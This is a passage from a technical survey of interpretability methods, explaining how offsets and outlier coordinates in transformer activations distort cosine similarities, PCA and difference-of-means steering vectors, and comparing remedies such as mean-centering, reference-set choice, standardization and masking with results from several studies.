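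Standardization worked best, improving the match in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers. Comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values helped in all layers, but often less. Subtracting only the mean helped in most layers but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have such high variance that they dominate the centered cosines too. Subtracting the mean and removing the top seven principal components failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

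Before the correction, the last layers matched the human ratings much worse than the middle ones did, and earlier work had concluded that late layers lose general information about word meaning. After the correction, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones or better, so they had kept this information even though the cosines didn't reflect it.

These models date from 2018 and 2019, but the problem persists. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a few coordinates 10 to 100 times above the median in every transformer it examined. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) repeated the comparison of similarity measures on 19 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model turned each sentence into a single vector, and Parupudi measured how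 closely the ranking of sentence pairs by similarity score matched human labels in seven datasets.

The gain from replacing the cosine with another measure was more closely related to outlier dimensions than to the offset. E5-large has a mean cosine of 0.70 between random pairs, but its most variable coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance. It is one of ten models in which no alternative beat the cosine by more than 0.001 on average. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower mean cosine, 0.57, but one coordinate holds 15% of its variance, and the best alternative beat the cosine by 0.067. Across all 19 models, the gain from switching measures had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the top coordinate (0.91 without GPT-2) and 0.69 with the mean cosine of random pairs. This matches the straight-line formula, in which the offset shifts and compresses all the cosines together and the unequal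 variances change their order.

In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, removing the top ten principal components raised the cosine's average rank correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten models, it lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those components carry useful information. As a control, Parupudi removed ten random directions from the nine concentrated models. This reduced the advantage of the alternative measures over the cosine by only 10%, compared with 87% for removing the top components.

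### Cosines between concept directions

Centering the activations first leaves a difference of means unchanged, because the offset cancels. Zeng and colleagues computed one steering vector for happy versus sad from sentences and another from images. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image is 53 times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence, and the centered cosine between the happy images and the happy sentences is −0.34. But the two steering vectors have a cosine of 0.47. Text and images occupy separate regions, and the direction from sad to happy is similar in both. The cosine between the text and image vectors was between 0.14 and 0.60 for five of their eight concepts and close to zero for the other three.

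Outlier dimensions cancel less reliably. A coordinate that is exactly constant disappears from the difference, but a very large one can dominate it by shifting a small percentage between the two classes. Suppose a coordinate averages 2,557, like the largest one in LLaMA2-7B, and is 1% larger for the positive examples. If each of the other 4,095 coordinates shifts by 0.2, the large one accounts for about 80% of the difference vector's squared length.

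The effect on the cosine follows from splitting the dot product. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the outlier coordinate's shares of the squared lengths of two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and let $c$ be the cosine between the directions when that coordinate is left out. If the coordinate has the same sign in both directions, then

$$\cos(d_1, d_2) = \sqrt{r_1 r_2} + \sqrt{(1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)}\; c$$

The first term is the outlier dimension's contribution. The second is the contribution of the other dimensions, which shrinks because the rest of each vector is shorter than the whole. If the two vectors have opposite signs in the outlier dimension, the first term is negative.

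When the shares are equal, the formula reduces to $r + (1 - r)\,c$, which has the same form as the formula for the offset, so the outlier can only raise the cosine. When the shares are very unequal, the outlier lowers it. With $r_1 = 0$, for example, the cosine is $\sqrt{1 - r_2}\; c$, because part of $d_2$'s length lies along a coordinate where $d_1$ is zero.

### Negation in four languages

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, provide data to check this. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight", in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they recorded a model's activations at the negated verb or at the last token of the sentence while it translated 150 pairs, then computed a difference of means. They compared the four languages'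 directions within each of six models.

In all three Gemma 3 models, one coordinate of the negation direction was far larger than the rest. The table shows the largest coordinate in each model and the mean cosine between languages before and after setting that coordinate to zero.

| Model | Size relative to the median coordinate | Share of squared length, by language | Mean cosine, raw | Mean cosine, coordinate zeroed |
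|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 525× | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,093× | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,198× | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54× | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 166× | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38× | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

The formula reproduces these numbers well. For Gemma-3-4B, with $c = 0.643$, it gives a cosine of 0.948 for two directions that both have the lowest share, 85.5%, and 0.974 for two that both have the highest, 92.6%. The measured mean is 0.960. The coordinate must have the same sign in all four languages, because a single opposite sign would make three of the six cosines strongly negative and the mean much lower. So chance doesn't explain the coordinate's shift, which must accompany negation or something that occurs with it in the sentence pairs. Nguyen and colleagues leave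 its origin open.

In Gemma-3-1B, the coordinate's share differs greatly between languages. For the pair with the most unequal shares, 0.2% and 52.7%, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.47, well below the 0.642 computed from the remaining coordinates. This is why the mean cosine rises when the coordinate is set to zero. In Qwen and Llama, the shares are so small that setting the coordinate to zero changes the mean cosine by at most 0.002.

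Without the correction, Gemma-3-4B appears to have nearly the same negation direction in every language, and Gemma-3-1B appears to have noticeably different ones. After it, all six models have mean cosines between 0.64 and 0.68. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the English sentences and changed only the language the model translated them into, the cosines were about 0.99 or higher, with the outlier coordinate again set to zero for Gemma. So the directions for different languages are clearly related but far from identical.

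The raw cosine in Gemma-3-4B carries little information, because two directions with nothing in common outside the outlier coordinate ($c = 0$) would still have a cosine of 0.86 to 0.93. The usual baseline, a cosine close to zero for unrelated directions, therefore doesn't fit. Godey and colleagues illustrate that baseline with vectors drawn from evenly spread distributions, whose cosines cluster more tightly around zero as the number of coordinates grows. The standard deviation of these cosines is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for UniAR, so 0.3 would be far above chance. Concept directions that share a large outlier coordinate aren't evenly spread, and chance alone can give them a cosine of 0.9.

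### The steering test

The outlier coordinate dominates the cosine comparison in Gemma, but the cosines don't show whether it matters for negation. Nguyen and colleagues tested that by steering. They multiplied the negation direction by 2, 4 or 6, then added it to the source sentence's activations to make the model translate a positive sentence as a negative one, or subtracted it to do the reverse. The flip rate is the share of translations that changed polarity while staying fluent, in the right language and otherwise faithful.

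They then set the outlier coordinate of the direction to zero, rescaled the vector to its original length, and repeated the experiment for all combinations of languages. The flip rates changed by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points on average in Gemma-3-1B, 4B and 12B, and by at most 3, 2 and 4 points. So the coordinate was unnecessary for flipping negation, even though it accounted for around 90% of the vector's squared length in the two larger models.

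Restoring the vector's length complicates the result a little. In Gemma-3-4B it makes all the other coordinates 2.6 to 3.7 times as large, so the test compares a vector that is mostly outlier with one whose other coordinates are much stronger. Flip rates within a language were already between 83% and 99%, which left little room for the extra strength to raise them, and it may have hidden a small loss from removing the outlier. Steering without restoring the length, or with the outlier coordinate alone, would separate the effect of the outlier from that of the extra strength.

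The test justifies leaving the coordinate out when comparing negation directions in these models, because a coordinate that makes no difference to the flips shouldn't affect whether two languages count as similar. The test doesn't show that the model can do without the coordinate, because Nguyen and colleagues edited the steering vector and left the model's own activations alone. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations of Gemma-3-4B itself, its predictions became much worse. The coordinate might also matter for the directions of other concepts, so each one needs its own steering test.

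### Similar directions and similar effects

Even a corrected cosine doesn't always show whether two directions have the same effect. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the corrected mean cosine is slightly higher in Llama-3.1-8B (0.657) than in Gemma-3-4B (0.643), but the directions transfer between languages better in Gemma. In Llama, the French direction removed negation from only 43–61% of sentences in the other three languages.

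Zeng and colleagues compared the cosine directly with transfer, which they measured as how well a steering vector from text works on images relative to a vector from images, and the reverse. Over 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation between the two was 0.38. For text vectors applied to images, it was 0.76 in UniAR but slightly negative in Emu3.5 and Liquid.

In Emu3.5, the most striking case, the text and image vectors had cosines close to zero for every concept except color, yet the text vectors steered images about 1.1 times as well as the image vectors did. This is partly because the image vectors were weak. Some were also noisy. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, when the image vectors for emotion and for left versus right were computed separately from two random halves of the image pairs, the two versions of each vector had a cosine of only 0.45 to 0.84. But noise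 alone can't produce cosines near zero. Even when the two versions have a cosine of 0.45, the vector from the full set should have a cosine of about 0.79 with its noise-free version, so noise would shrink a true similarity by roughly a fifth.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found the same thing within a single modality, using steering vectors trained for the same behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat with seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. So two concept directions with a low cosine can still have similar effects, and a high cosine can come from a single coordinate that has no effect on the concept.

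## Centering steering vectors, and which mean to subtract

A misleading cosine similarity affects only how people interpret the model, but a steering vector is added to the model's activations, so anything it contains besides the concept also reaches later layers. Subtracting a mean removes the largest unwanted part, the shared offset. Researchers subtract different means, though, and each leaves different unwanted components in the vector.

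### What cancels

In the additive model $x = b + af + v$, the mean of one class is roughly $b + \bar{a}f$, so steering with it adds the offset $b$ along with the concept. In the toy example, the mean of the positive class is $(4, 10, 0)$. The constant second coordinate accounts for 86% of this vector's squared length, and the vector's cosine with the overall mean is 0.996. Using it to raise the concept coordinate by 2 also raises the second coordinate by 5. Real class means are probably no better. In layers 2 through 8 of GPT-2, the offset is about three quarters as long as a typical activation, and averaging removes most of $v$, so a class mean there is nearly all offset.

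In a difference of two class means the offset cancels, so centering the activations beforehand changes nothing, even if the offset is poorly estimated. Mean-centering, which subtracts the mean of ordinary text from one class mean, is itself a difference of means with ordinary text as the negative class. Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that older contrastive methods center implicitly, and for a difference of means this is exactly true.

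The offset cancels only if it is the same on both sides. Phi-2's mean activation differs between prose and code, so subtracting one from the other leaves part of the offset in the vector. Cancellation also requires that the context only add a fixed vector, and in real models the context does slightly more. Scherbakov and colleagues ran the same stories through Qwen3-8B once as the user's message and once as the assistant's reply. Within each format, the wrapping text was identical for a concept and its opposite, so if it had only added a fixed vector, both formats would have produced the same concept vectors. The average cosine similarity between the vectors from the two formats was 0.955. The vectors that changed most were for concepts about how a response is written, such as verbosity versus terseness, while the vector for comforting versus tormenting hardly changed.

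### Sampling noise and outlier coordinates

The two class means come from finite samples, so the difference also contains noise. If coordinate $k$ has standard deviation $\sigma_k$ within each class, the noise in that coordinate of the difference has standard deviation

$$\sigma_k \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}}$$

The third coordinate of the toy example is unrelated to the concept and has a standard deviation of 5. With 50 examples per class, the difference between the class means in this coordinate has a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/50} = 1$, compared with a separation of 2 in the concept coordinate. The last column of the table assumes that sampling error shifts this difference by one standard error.

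| Examples per class | Noise in the third coordinate | Cosine between estimate and concept |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 128 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.99 |

A coordinate with ten times the standard deviation needs a hundred times as many examples to get the same error in its estimated mean, so the outlier dimensions largely determine how much data a researcher needs.

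Real vectors seem to follow this rule closely. If the total noise variance falls as $1/n$, two vectors from independent samples should have a cosine of about $1/(1 + \kappa/n)$, where $\kappa$ is the noise variance with one example per class, divided by the squared length of the true difference. Scherbakov and colleagues found cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories per side, which imply a $\kappa$ between 9 and 12.5 (it is 12.5 in the toy example). With 128 stories, the formula predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93, which is what they measured.

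For those samples they drew the two sides independently. When they kept each story with its partner, vectors from different samples of 250 pairs had cosines of 0.988 to 0.990 with each other. That implies a $\kappa$ of only 2.5 to 3, so pairing removed roughly three quarters of the noise variance, about as much as using four times as many unpaired stories would.

Massive activations cause an error that more data does not remove. Suppose a researcher averages over all tokens of each text and the first token has a value of 2,557 in one coordinate, as in LLaMA2-7B. That token adds 25.6 to the average in a 100-token text and 6.4 in a 400-token text. If the positive texts have 100 tokens and the negative ones 400, the token adds 19.2 to that coordinate of the difference of means, while a typical coordinate of a single activation is around 0.2. The steering vector then mostly encodes text length.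 Dropping the first tokens or matching the lengths prevents this, though periods and newlines can cause a smaller error of the same kind.

### Mean-centering as a method

Jorgensen and colleagues introduced mean-centering for steering in 2023. They wanted to steer toward a behavior that a set of texts exhibits, without having to name its opposite. Their algorithm has few steps:

1. Run the model on the target texts and average the activations at one layer over all token positions.
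2. Do the same for a sample of the model's training text.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Add the result, times a strength, at the last token position of the prompt.

The target set for each genre was only 200 stories of at most ten lines, written by GPT-3.5. The reference set was 200 passages of web text, each under 500 tokens, from a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

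The best-known result is the genre words from GPT-2 XL's layer 29, where all three uncentered lists were identical. The pattern was much the same at layer 40, where "massive", "unthinkable" and "enormous" led the uncentered lists for all three genres. After centering, the science fiction list there began with "humanity", "humankind" and "interstellar". At layer 1, the uncentered lists differed from each other but were no more useful, and the sports list was mostly unprintable characters. This fits the measured offset, which is small at the start of GPT-2 XL and grows over the first few layers. These lists show which tokens a vector matches, but not whether it steers the model.

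To test steering, Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first halves of 95 toxic online comments and let it write the rest. One classifier scored the continuations for toxicity and another for positive sentiment. A centered vector from 500 short loving passages did best on both scores, beating the same vector without centering and the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate". A centered vector from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive, which suggests that the output reflects the choice of target texts.

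Jorgensen and colleagues chose strengths that minimized toxicity, but they list only one value, 65, for the loving texts. If they used it for both the centered and uncentered vectors, the comparison mixes the effect of the uncentered vector's direction with the effect of its much greater length. Low toxicity is also a weak standard by itself. Some of the sample continuations for the loving vector are little more than the word "love" repeated in sentence after sentence.

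They also steered stories from one genre to another, which is hard to do with vectors built from opposites. In all three genre pairs, GPT-2 Small used more words typical of the new genre and fewer typical of the old one. They compared the results only with unsteered text, so the experiment shows that centered vectors work but not how much the centering contributed.

Centering can improve function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. The simplest way to build one is to average the activations at the end of prompts that each list several examples of the task. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, adding this vector at layer 15 to prompts without examples gave an average accuracy of 29.2% over six tasks. Subtracting the training mean from the vector first raised accuracy to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from country capitals and English-to-French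 translation. Antonyms, capitalization, past tenses and plurals improved only slightly, and at some layers centering didn't help.

Differences in mean cosine between layers did not predict where centering helped, although Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where the offset is largest. This isn't very surprising, because the mean cosine compares $b$ with the variation between tokens, whereas the harm to a steering vector depends on how long $b$ is relative to $\bar{a}f$ and on how the model reacts to extra offset. A layer can have a high mean cosine and still represent the concept strongly.

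In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) repeated the function-vector test on GPT-J with five of the six tasks and the same 200 reference passages. They searched over layers and strengths separately for each method, so the objection about vector length doesn't apply. The table shows each method's best accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Added vector | Added vector, centered | Conceptor | Conceptor, centered |
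|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalization | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

Centering improved the added vector on every task, by 14.7 percentage points on average. The last two columns use a conceptor, a matrix that multiplies the activation instead of shifting it:

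$$C = R(R + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

The conceptor keeps the directions in which the task's activations are large and shrinks the others. Centering improved it by only 1.3 points on average, probably because the offset is just one of the many directions $R$ describes, whereas it can make up most of a single averaged vector. Even without centering, the conceptor did better than the centered vector on all five tasks, so the offset was only part of what limited the simple average. The replication used the same model and reference text as the original, so it makes the gain more certain in that setting but doesn't show whether it holds for other models or reference texts.

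### Training text, baseline words and the grand mean

With the reference texts as the negative class, the additive model's formula for a difference of means reads

$$\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{ref}} = (\bar{a}_{\text{target}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ref}})\, f + (\bar{v}_{\text{target}} - \bar{v}_{\text{ref}})$$

The second bracket contains every difference between the two sets of texts other than the concept. If it were zero, the choice of reference would change only the vector's length, not its direction. The bracket distorts the direction most when $\bar{a}_{\text{ref}}$ is close to $\bar{a}_{\text{target}}$, because the concept term is then small.

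Ordinary training text is easy to obtain and contains little of most concepts, which keeps the first bracket large, but it also differs from the target texts in almost every other way. Jorgensen and colleagues used short, dramatic sports stories written by GPT-3.5 as their target texts and miscellaneous web text as their reference, so the vector reflects dramatic fiction as well as sport. At layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, the centered sports list included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding". The five sample continuations that they steered from science fiction toward sports describe battles, deaths and surges of emotion, and none mentions a sport. Subtracting the average over all three genres would have removed what the stories have in common.

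The function vectors have a similar residue. The target activations all come from the colon at the end of a list of word pairs, while the reference is an average over every position in web text, so the difference includes the format of the prompt as well as the task. Here the residue might help, since the model has to answer in that format when given only "England:".

Using a reference in the same format as the target avoids this. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for single words such as "Jupiter". They put the word into the model's chat format as a user message, recorded the activation at the word itself, and subtracted the average over 100 baseline words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge". The baseline words were in the same chat format, so the subtraction removes the format's effect. They preferred this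 to pairs of contrasting sentences because the wording of such sentences can end up in the vector. For pictures, they subtracted the average activation of a plain gray image, since the text baseline would be the wrong offset for images.

One test of the vectors used images optimized until their activations in Gemma 3 4B pointed the same way as a word's vector. Another model, told only the category, recognized the intended animal in about half of the images made from layer 1. So the centered vectors carry information about the particular word, though the test doesn't show whether uncentered vectors would have done as well. The method uses only one example per concept, so the target's own $v$ isn't averaged out. The vector for "Jupiter" also contains whatever distinguishes proper nouns, rare words or astronomy from the average baseline word.

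A fourth option is the grand mean, the average of the class means of many concepts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use it as the first step of a longer method. For $K$ classes with means $\mu_c$,

$$\mu_t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \mu_c = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\big(\mu_t - \bar{\mu}_{\text{others}}\big)$$

where $\bar{\mu}_{\text{others}}$ is the average of the other $K-1$ class means. Including the target in the grand mean only shortens the vector a little. With two classes, the result is half the ordinary difference of means and points the same way. The gain has to come from having many other concepts, whose texts share the target's format and style without sharing its content.

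On AxBench, Xenos and colleagues found that grand-mean vectors steered better than ordinary difference-of-means vectors in all three models they tested. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how strongly the concept appears, how fluent the text is, and how well it follows the instruction. In Gemma-2-9B, the ordinary difference of means scored 0.48, and the gains they report imply about 0.66 for the grand mean. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding values are about 0.31 and 0.60. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored around 1.0 in every model.

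The full method, which processes the vector further, got most of the benefit from 5 to 10 concepts besides the shared concept-free set. The score was 0.811 with 10, 0.814 with 20, and lower with 50. A larger set is more likely to include concepts related to the target. These raise $\bar{a}_{\text{ref}}$, so subtracting it removes part of the target concept. The later steps also use the extra concepts, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from the mean.

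### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues also measured what happens when the second bracket is large. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups by their activations, and built two training sets of the same size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group.

The grand-mean vectors scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed set, a 46% drop. With the skewed set, their cosine with the planted topic's direction was 0.849, so about 72% of their squared length lay along that direction. If every class had shared the topic equally, subtracting the grand mean would have removed it.

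The vector still contained the concept. When Xenos and colleagues used the known topic labels to delete the topic component, the score rose to 0.583, slightly above the score with the natural mix. The topic component had lowered the score by taking up part of the vector's length. Xenos and colleagues rescale every vector to a length relative to the activation it is added to, so the rest of the vector got only about half of that length. A higher strength would have increased the topic component by the same factor.

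This test is small, with ten concepts and a language model as the judge, and few real data sets are as skewed as 90%. But the skew in real data is usually unknown, and centering doesn't reveal it. Cosines between vectors from two halves of the data wouldn't reveal it either, because both halves contain the same topic.

### Naming an opposite

Scherbakov and colleagues reject the grand mean partly for this reason. Texts about different emotions come from separate requests to a language model, so their topics, register and plots can differ by accident. Sofroniew and colleagues remove neutral components from their emotion vectors afterwards. Scherbakov and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, and use shared setups in their own data to try to prevent these differences.

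They also object that the meaning of a grand-mean vector depends on the list of concepts. Most emotions on a typical list are negative, so subtracting the list's average from the mean for "calm" gives a vector that mostly points from negative to positive feeling. Adding one concept to a list of $K$ moves the grand mean by only $1/(K+1)$ of the distance to the new class mean, or 0.6% for 171 emotions. A few additions to a long list therefore hardly change the vector, although a lopsided list still skews it.

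Subtracting the mean for an opposite concept makes the vector's meaning explicit, but it doesn't remove the general component. Anxiety is also a negative emotion, so the difference between calm and anxious stories includes the contrast between positive and negative feeling. Isolating calmness would require an opposite that is equally pleasant, perhaps excitement. The vector also contains the opposite's own features, so adding it pushes the model away from anxiety as well as toward calm, and the two effects can't be separated afterwards.

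Careful matching doesn't remove every effect of the texts' source. Scherbakov and colleagues used stories written by two language models and extracted vectors from each writer's stories separately. The median cosine between the two versions was about 0.87 in all three models they studied. Sampling noise can't explain so low a value, since vectors from random halves of the stories had cosines of 0.994 or higher. Any style shared by both sides of the contrast cancels, so the difference must come from how the two writers depict the contrast itself. The vectors from each writer's stories still classified the other writer's stories almost perfectly.

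### What counts as absence

A neutral reference is harder to choose than an opposite, because a text can fail to express a concept in many ways. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote several references for each of three concepts in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, keeping the topic the same. For depression, the target sentence might be "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal." One reference describes ordinary functioning (the hobbies are about as interesting as before), another denies the symptom (they have not lost their ordinary appeal), and a third describes flourishing (they bring excitement and delight). For positive sentiment about a film, the references are a negative opinion, a plain fact about watching the film, and a statement of having no strong feelings about it.

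They computed the difference of means on some topics, then measured what fraction of the squared length of the corresponding difference on unseen topics lay along it. For one held-out difference, this fraction is the squared cosine between the two vectors. It should be high for a vector that captures the concept, because the concept is what the topics have in common.

| Concept | Reference | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-3B | OLMo-3-7B |
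|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Flourishing | 23.1% | 22.0% | 20.2% | 33.9% | 20.7% |
| Depression | Ordinary functioning | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.7% | 46.2% | 16.3% |
| Depression | Symptom denied | 80.3% | 68.0% | 68.6% | 88.7% | 29.2% |
| Positive sentiment | Negative opinion | 24.4% | 40.8% | 35.1% | 22.3% | 19.0% |
| Positive sentiment | Plain fact | 52.6% | 37.3% | 42.0% | 65.9% | 11.1% |
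| Positive sentiment | No strong feelings | 87.7% | 75.6% | 79.6% | 92.9% | 17.0% |
| Left-leaning policy | Right-leaning policy | 14.4% | 6.4% | 8.5% | 33.0% | 2.2% |
| Left-leaning policy | Plain fact | 62.3% | 65.1% | 57.3% | 58.6% | 59.5% |
| Left-leaning policy | Undecided | 58.2% | 63.8% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

The choice of reference made a large difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depression vector carried over to new topics at 80.3% when the reference denied the symptom and at 23.1% when it described flourishing, though even 23.1% is far above chance for vectors with several hundred or thousand coordinates. The main exception is sentiment in OLMo, where the values were low for every reference.

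The high values for denial don't show that it is the best reference, because the denial sentences share a formula. Each one contains a "not", so the vector probably contains a good deal of negation, which is the same for hobbies, sleep and appetite. The political vectors show the problem more plainly. The left-leaning sentences state a preference, while the neutral ones report that the public is discussing proposals or that the speaker hasn't decided. The difference between them is largely that the left-leaning sentences take a position, which right-leaning sentences do too. Using right-leaning sentences as the reference cancels that component, and what remains depends so much on the policy in question that only 2% to 33% carries over. A good concept direction must carry over to new topics, but the second bracket can carry over as well.

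Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained a linear readout to tell each concept from its opposite, then added vectors of equal length to the activations of unseen sentences. Vectors computed with an opposite reference moved the readout by 0.294 standardized units on average, compared with 0.055 for vectors computed with a neutral or absence reference. The test favors the opposite reference because the readout was trained on that same contrast. It also measures edited activations rather than generated text. Still, the fivefold gap means that most of the neutral-reference vector has little to do with which side of the contrast a sentence is on.

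The reference also determines what subtracting the vector does. Subtracting a vector computed as positive minus negative sentiment pushes the model toward negative opinions. A researcher who wants the model to stop expressing opinions about films needs a reference set of sentences without opinions, and has to check that the vector doesn't mainly encode the wording of those sentences.

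## Standardizing, masking and removing components

Subtracting the mean shifts activations without changing the shape of their distribution. A coordinate that ranges from −200 to 200 still spans 400 after centering, so it can still dominate PC1, cosine similarity and the sampling error of a steering vector. Researchers deal with unequal variance by rescaling coordinates, dropping coordinates or tokens, or removing directions. Each remedy changes only some estimators.

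### Standardization

Standardization subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Every coordinate that varies at all then has a variance of 1, so none can dominate by size alone.

Suppose activations have 101 coordinates and half the examples are positive for a concept. In each of the first 100 coordinates, positive examples average +1 and negative ones −1, with independent noise of variance 1. The last coordinate is unrelated to the concept and has a variance of 10,000. Each of the first 100 coordinates has a variance of 2, and any two of them have a covariance of 1 because both shift with the label. The variance along the concept direction, which weights these 100 coordinates equally, is 1 + 100 = 101. In PCA on the raw activations, PC1 is the outlier coordinate, with 98% of the total variance, and PC2 is the concept direction,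 with 1%.

Standardization divides each concept coordinate by $\sqrt{2}$, which leaves it with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 1/2 with each of the other concept coordinates. The variance along the concept direction (its eigenvalue in PCA) becomes $1 + 99 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 50.5$, and the outlier's variance becomes 1. The concept direction is now PC1 and accounts for half of the total variance.

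Standardization works here because the concept's 100 coordinates vary together, while the outlier varies independently of them. In the three-coordinate toy example, the concept occupies only one coordinate, so after standardization it and the unrelated third coordinate both have a variance of 1, and PC1 could be either. Standardization also doesn't help against an unrelated feature spread across many coordinates. A topic that shifts 200 other coordinates by ±1 would have an eigenvalue of 100.5 and would still rank above the concept, as it did before standardization.

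Standardization also handles rare extreme values poorly. If a coordinate is 2,557 at the first of 4,096 tokens and close to zero elsewhere, its standardized value at that token is still about 64, and the ordinary variation at all the other tokens shrinks by a factor of about 40. In coordinates that hardly vary, dividing by the tiny standard deviation magnifies any noise.

Rescaling can distort a concept direction in a similar way. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, computed vectors for 171 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 27B and listed the vocabulary tokens that best matched each one. Gemma's final normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, as large as about 82. When Hollowell applied this normalization to the vectors before matching them to tokens, "guilt" dropped out of the top five tokens for the guilty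 vector, and word fragments filled the list for sadness. Hollowell attributes this to the factors, which suit complete activations but amplify directions unrelated to the emotion when applied to a difference of means.

### Standardized differences of means

Standardization has no effect on a difference of means used for steering, but a large effect on one used for reading. Let $d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. In standardized coordinates, its entries are $d_k / \sigma_k$. Before adding it to a running model, a researcher has to convert it back to the model's own units, which multiplies each entry by $\sigma_k$:

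$$\sigma_k \cdot \frac{d_k}{\sigma_k} = d_k$$

The result is the original vector, with any error it had in the outlier coordinate.

To read a new activation, the researcher takes the dot product of the standardized difference with the standardized activation:

$$\sum_k \frac{d_k}{\sigma_k} \cdot \frac{x_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} = \sum_k \frac{d_k}{\sigma_k^2}\,(x_k - \mu_k)$$

Converting from standardized units back to the model's own units multiplies coordinate $k$ of a displacement by $\sigma_k$ but divides coordinate $k$ of a weight vector by $\sigma_k$. In the model's own units, the weights are the difference divided by the variances.

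The table applies this to the 101-coordinate example with 100 examples per class. The true difference between the class means in the outlier coordinate is zero, but the estimated difference has a sampling error of about $100\sqrt{2/100} = 14.1$. The last column shows the gap between the two classes' average scores on new examples, in within-class standard deviations.

| Vector used as reading weights | Each concept coordinate | Outlier coordinate | Separation |
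|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 2 | 14.1 | 0.28 |
| $d / \sigma$ | 1.41 | 0.14 | 14 |
| $d / \sigma^2$ | 1 | 0.0014 | 20 |

Reading with $d$ is barely better than guessing, although $d$ has a cosine of 0.82 with the true concept direction. Dividing $d$ by the variances separates the classes almost perfectly. The middle row uses the standardized vector without converting it back, a mistake that gives neither the observed displacement nor the right weights.

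The weights in the last row are not a substitute for the steering vector. If the concept also shifted the outlier coordinate by 50, a steering vector that reproduced the shift would include those 50 units, while the weight on that coordinate would be about 0.005. Marks and Tegmark's probe direction, which divides by the full covariance instead of each coordinate's variance, likewise had much less effect on LLaMA-2-13B than the difference of means.

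Standardization matters for a logistic-regression probe only if training penalizes large weights. Without a penalty, training can rescale each weight to compensate, and the predictions stay the same. A penalty favors raw outlier coordinates, because a tiny weight on one is enough to move the score. After standardization, the same typical effect on the score incurs the same penalty for every coordinate. Full whitening extends standardization to correlated coordinates by multiplying the centered activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) describes LEACE, a concept-removal method that uses such a matrix.

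### Masking coordinates

Masking sets a few coordinates to zero. Unlike standardization, it changes the steering vector. In the 101-coordinate example, masking the outlier raises the cosine between $d$ and the concept direction from 0.82 to almost 1. Masking removes little of a concept direction that is spread over many coordinates. If the direction is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, masking one removes about 0.02% of its squared length.

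Different rules can select different coordinates to mask, and the right rule depends on how the concept direction is estimated. In the three-coordinate toy example, the constant second coordinate supplies 92% of the average dot product between two activations, so a rule based on dot products or cosines would mask it. This lowers the inflated cosines but doesn't help a difference of means, where the constant has already cancelled. A rule based on variance would mask the third coordinate. Masking it makes the concept PC1 after centering and removes the largest sampling error. For an existing concept direction, the simplest rule is to compare its largest coordinate with its median one. The outlier in Gemma 3's negation directions is visible in this comparison.

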